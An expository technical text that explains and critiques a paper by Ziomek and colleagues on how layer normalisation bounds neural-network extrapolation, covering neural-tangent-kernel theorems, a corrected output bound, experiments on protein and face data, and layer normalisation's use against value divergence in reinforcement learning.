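This limit keeps confidence below 1 in exact arithmetic, but it can be extremely close to 1. For example, a normalisation of 4,096 numbers with γ = 1 and β = 0 has an output vector of length up to 64. If the weight vectors of two tokens differ by a vector of length 1, their logits can differ by as much as 64. With G = 64 and 100,000 tokens, the formula allows a confidence of 1 − 1.6·10⁻²³, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to exactly 1.

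### Wide networks without normalisation

The bound for a finite network depends on its trained weights, so it can't be computed before training. Ziomek and colleagues instead look for a bound that depends on the training data. They consider infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence with squared error, and use the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) to predict the result of training. Their statements are about the average output over random initial weights.

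Their Theorem 3.1 states that without normalisation, some finite training set makes this average unbounded. One example, from the previous section, is the training set containing only the value 1 at t = 0.

The general proof covers activations for which multiplying the input by α > 0 multiplies the output by αᵖ, with p above ½. After L layers, scaling a point by α makes its kernel with a training input grow like α to the power pᴸ. For ReLUs, p = 1 and the growth is linear at any depth, but for the squared ReLU with three layers it is of order α⁸. Ziomek and colleagues choose training inputs whose pairwise angles are all below 90 degrees, which makes the leading term of every kernel value positive. The trained network is a weighted sum of these kernel values, and the proof evaluates it at increasingly distant points in the direction of a training input for which the leading terms do not cancel.

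The theorem does not say that every dataset causes growth. If all labels are zero, for instance, the average output is zero everywhere.

### What one normalisation does to the kernel

Theorem 3.2 states that if the network contains at least one layer normalisation, K(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. The kernel is a sum of contributions from the layers, and each contribution is the product of the size of the layer's input and the sensitivity of the final output to that layer's result.

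The inputs to layers after the normalisation no longer grow with x. In a ReLU network, inputs to the earlier layers still grow like α, but the sensitivity shrinks. Layer normalisation returns the same result for αu as for u, apart from the effect of the small constant ε, so its derivative at αu is 1/α times its derivative at u. This cancels the growth of the inputs.

*Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) had already made a similar argument for one hidden layer. With layer normalisation, the kernel between a fixed input and a distant one stays below a constant instead of growing linearly. The paper calls this an intuitive explanation rather than a rigorous proof.

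The effect is easiest to see when the normalisation follows the first linear layer. Ziomek and colleagues give a proof that the kernel then depends only on the angle between the two inputs, once each has a constant appended for the bias, so K(x, x) is the same at every x. In one step they wrongly treat uuᵀ/m, a matrix of rank one, as if it approached a multiple of the identity. The conclusion still holds, because the derivative of the normalisation depends only on the normalised values, apart from a factor 1/σ that cancels the growth of the inputs.

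With one hidden layer of ReLUs, this normalisation removes the factor ‖x‖‖x′‖ from the kernel in the previous section, leaving only the part that depends on the angle. If the only training value is 1 at t = 0, normalisation divides the old function by √(1 + t²).

| t | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without normalisation | 1 | 0.91 | 2.1 | 16.4 | infinite |
| With normalisation | 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159 |

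### Deriving the bound

If the kernel is bounded, the network is bounded for every training set. Let A be the matrix of kernel values between the n training inputs, y the list of labels, and λmin the smallest eigenvalue of A, which must be positive. The average trained network f is the kernel regression from the previous section, with coefficients c = A⁻¹y.

Any kernel is a dot product of feature vectors, K(x, x′) = ψ(x)·ψ(x′). We can therefore write f(x) = ψ(x)·w with w = c₁ψ(x₁) + … + cₙψ(xₙ). The lengths of both vectors have simple limits:

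‖ψ(x)‖² = K(x, x) ≤ C,

‖w‖² = cᵀAc = yᵀA⁻¹y ≤ ‖y‖²/λmin ≤ n·max|y|²/λmin.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, so

|f(x)| ≤ max|y| · √(C·n/λmin) for every x.

Ziomek and colleagues print a different constant in their Theorem 3.3,

n · √(C·max|y|/λmin).

The printed bound cannot be right in general, because doubling all labels doubles f but raises the bound only by a factor of √2. With one training point and the normalisation right after the first linear layer, λmin equals C and the printed bound is √|y|. For a label of 4 the bound is 2, but the trained network returns 4 at the training point. The proof replaces the length of y by √(n·max|y|) instead of √n·max|y|, and there are similar errors with the kernel values and the inverse matrix. The printed bound is √(n/max|y|) times the one derived above, so it follows from the derived bound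 unless max|y| exceeds n, the number of training points. In larger datasets it is usually valid but looser.

Even the corrected bound can be far above the actual output. For the normalised kernel above, with labels 1 at t = 0 and −1 at t = 0.1, the two inputs are so similar that λmin is only 0.021, and the bound is 9.8. The output never exceeds about 3.2 in absolute value. This is still about three times the largest label, so a bounded network's output can go outside the range of its training labels.

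The bound also weakens as the dataset grows. The eigenvalues of A average at most C, so λmin is at most C, and the bound is at least √n·max|y|. For 40,000 training points, the bound is at least 200 times the largest label.

An appendix extends the result to GELU and SiLU, and to a wide range of architectures that begin with a linear layer and a layer normalisation, including those with convolutions and attention. The extended theorem bounds the average of |f(x)| instead of the absolute value of the average of f(x). If all labels are zero, this bound would imply that every trained network returns zero everywhere, but away from the data each network keeps part of its random initial output. The proof establishes only the bound on the absolute value of the average.

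### Why the bound needs training

Each network with this architecture that minimises the training loss has bounded outputs, but Ziomek and colleagues conclude in Proposition 3.4 that no single number bounds the outputs of all such networks. The architecture alone therefore does not give a bound that depends only on the data.

Their construction makes the normalisation almost harmless by adding large constants to its input. To pass on a single number t, a linear layer produces (B, t, −t, −B), whose mean is zero and whose variance is (B² + t²)/2. Normalising these four numbers, applying ReLUs, subtracting the third result from the second and multiplying by B/√2 gives

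t/√(1 + (t/B)²).

With B = 1,000, the network outputs 0.9999995 at t = 1, 99.5 at t = 100 and 995 at t = 10,000. The output almost equals t near the data and levels off at 1,000. We can make it level off as far out as we like by increasing B.

For any finite B the copy is slightly inexact, so the construction only approximately minimises the loss. A spare hidden unit after the normalisation avoids this problem if it is off at every training point and on at some distant input. Its output weight can then take any value without changing the training loss, as with the added kink in the previous section.

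Theorem 3.3 excludes such solutions because, in the infinite-width limit, gradient descent from random weights selects one particular function among those that fit the data. For a single finite network, the bound that uses its trained weights is the safer guarantee, since it holds however the network was trained.

### Experiments on curves, proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues tested ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, with layer normalisation at both hidden layers, only the first, only the second, or neither. On the one-input curves from the previous section, all three normalised versions soon levelled off outside the training range, and the position of the normalisation made little difference. When the target was a straight line, only the network without normalisation continued it correctly.

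They also computed the kernel of finite networks before training, for pairs of inputs between −25 and 25. The kernel kept growing with the size of the inputs in networks without normalisation, reaching values orders of magnitude higher than in the normalised networks. In the normalised networks it quickly levelled off and depended mainly on whether the two inputs had the same sign.

The second experiment used nine physical and chemical features of 45,730 protein structures to predict the root mean square deviation of atomic distances, a measure of structural similarity. The training set contained 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, and the ordinary test set contained the other 10%. The roughly 1,100 larger proteins formed the out-of-distribution test set. The experiment also included XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees, for comparison. The table gives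 the average R² over ten runs, where 0 is no better than always predicting the test average.

| Method | Smaller proteins | Larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation at every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| At the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| At the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The methods were almost equally accurate on smaller proteins, but normalisation clearly helped on larger ones. The plain network made more extreme predictions for the larger proteins, and its errors grew fastest with surface area.

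Boundedness cannot be the whole explanation. Decision trees return constants, so XGBoost's predictions are bounded too, yet it had the lowest score on larger proteins. The theorem's bound is also at least 200 times the largest label for a training set of this size, so it would not rule out the plain network's errors. Normalisation evidently changes which function the network learns at moderate distances, and little about that change follows from the theorem.

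In the third experiment, networks estimated people's ages from a dataset of more than 20,000 photographs of faces, aged 0 to 116, with five ethnicity labels. Ziomek and colleagues trained on the faces labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian and tested on those labelled "Others". A fixed, pretrained residual network turned each photograph into features, and only the layers after it varied. Over 250 runs, the average R² on the unseen group was 0.47 with normalisation at the first hidden layer and 0.42 with normalisation at both. Normalisation at the second layer alone did worse than either, but still clearly better than none. All versions were about equally accurate on the four groups used in training. Because these are ordinary photographs in the usual pixel range, this test is even further from the theorem's setting than the protein experiment.

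Ziomek and colleagues say that bounded extrapolation may be wrong, because continuing a linear trend is right for some data. They motivate their work with a robot arm whose controller might output extreme voltages when a camera image is unusually bright. Clamping the output at a chosen maximum gives a tighter guarantee against this and keeps the network CPWA. The reason to prefer normalisation is therefore its better predictions in experiments like the one with proteins.

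### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning had already used the finite bound to keep a network's estimates from diverging. Many of their methods train a network, called the critic, to estimate how much reward an action will eventually bring. The critic learns partly from its own estimates, including those for actions missing from the recorded data. If it overestimates the reward for those actions, the error can feed back into training and grow until the estimates diverge.

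*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) adds layer normalisation to the critic so that its value estimates cannot exceed a limit set by the norm of the last layer's weights, even for actions outside the dataset. In a small demonstration, a ReLU network with one hidden layer extrapolated without bound, and normalisation greatly reduced the effect. In the full method, layer normalisation also improved performance by reducing divergence. Unlike some other remedies, it does not restrict the system to actions close to those in the data.

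In a later test, the benefit depended on where the normalisation was applied. *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added layer normalisation to TD3+BC, a method that learns from recorded data, on two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah. Besides the critic, this method trains an actor, the network that chooses the actions. Normalising both networks gave the fastest and most stable training on each robot. But on HalfCheetah, normalising only the actor made training worse than normalising neither network. Normalising only the actor still allows the critic's estimates to grow without limit.
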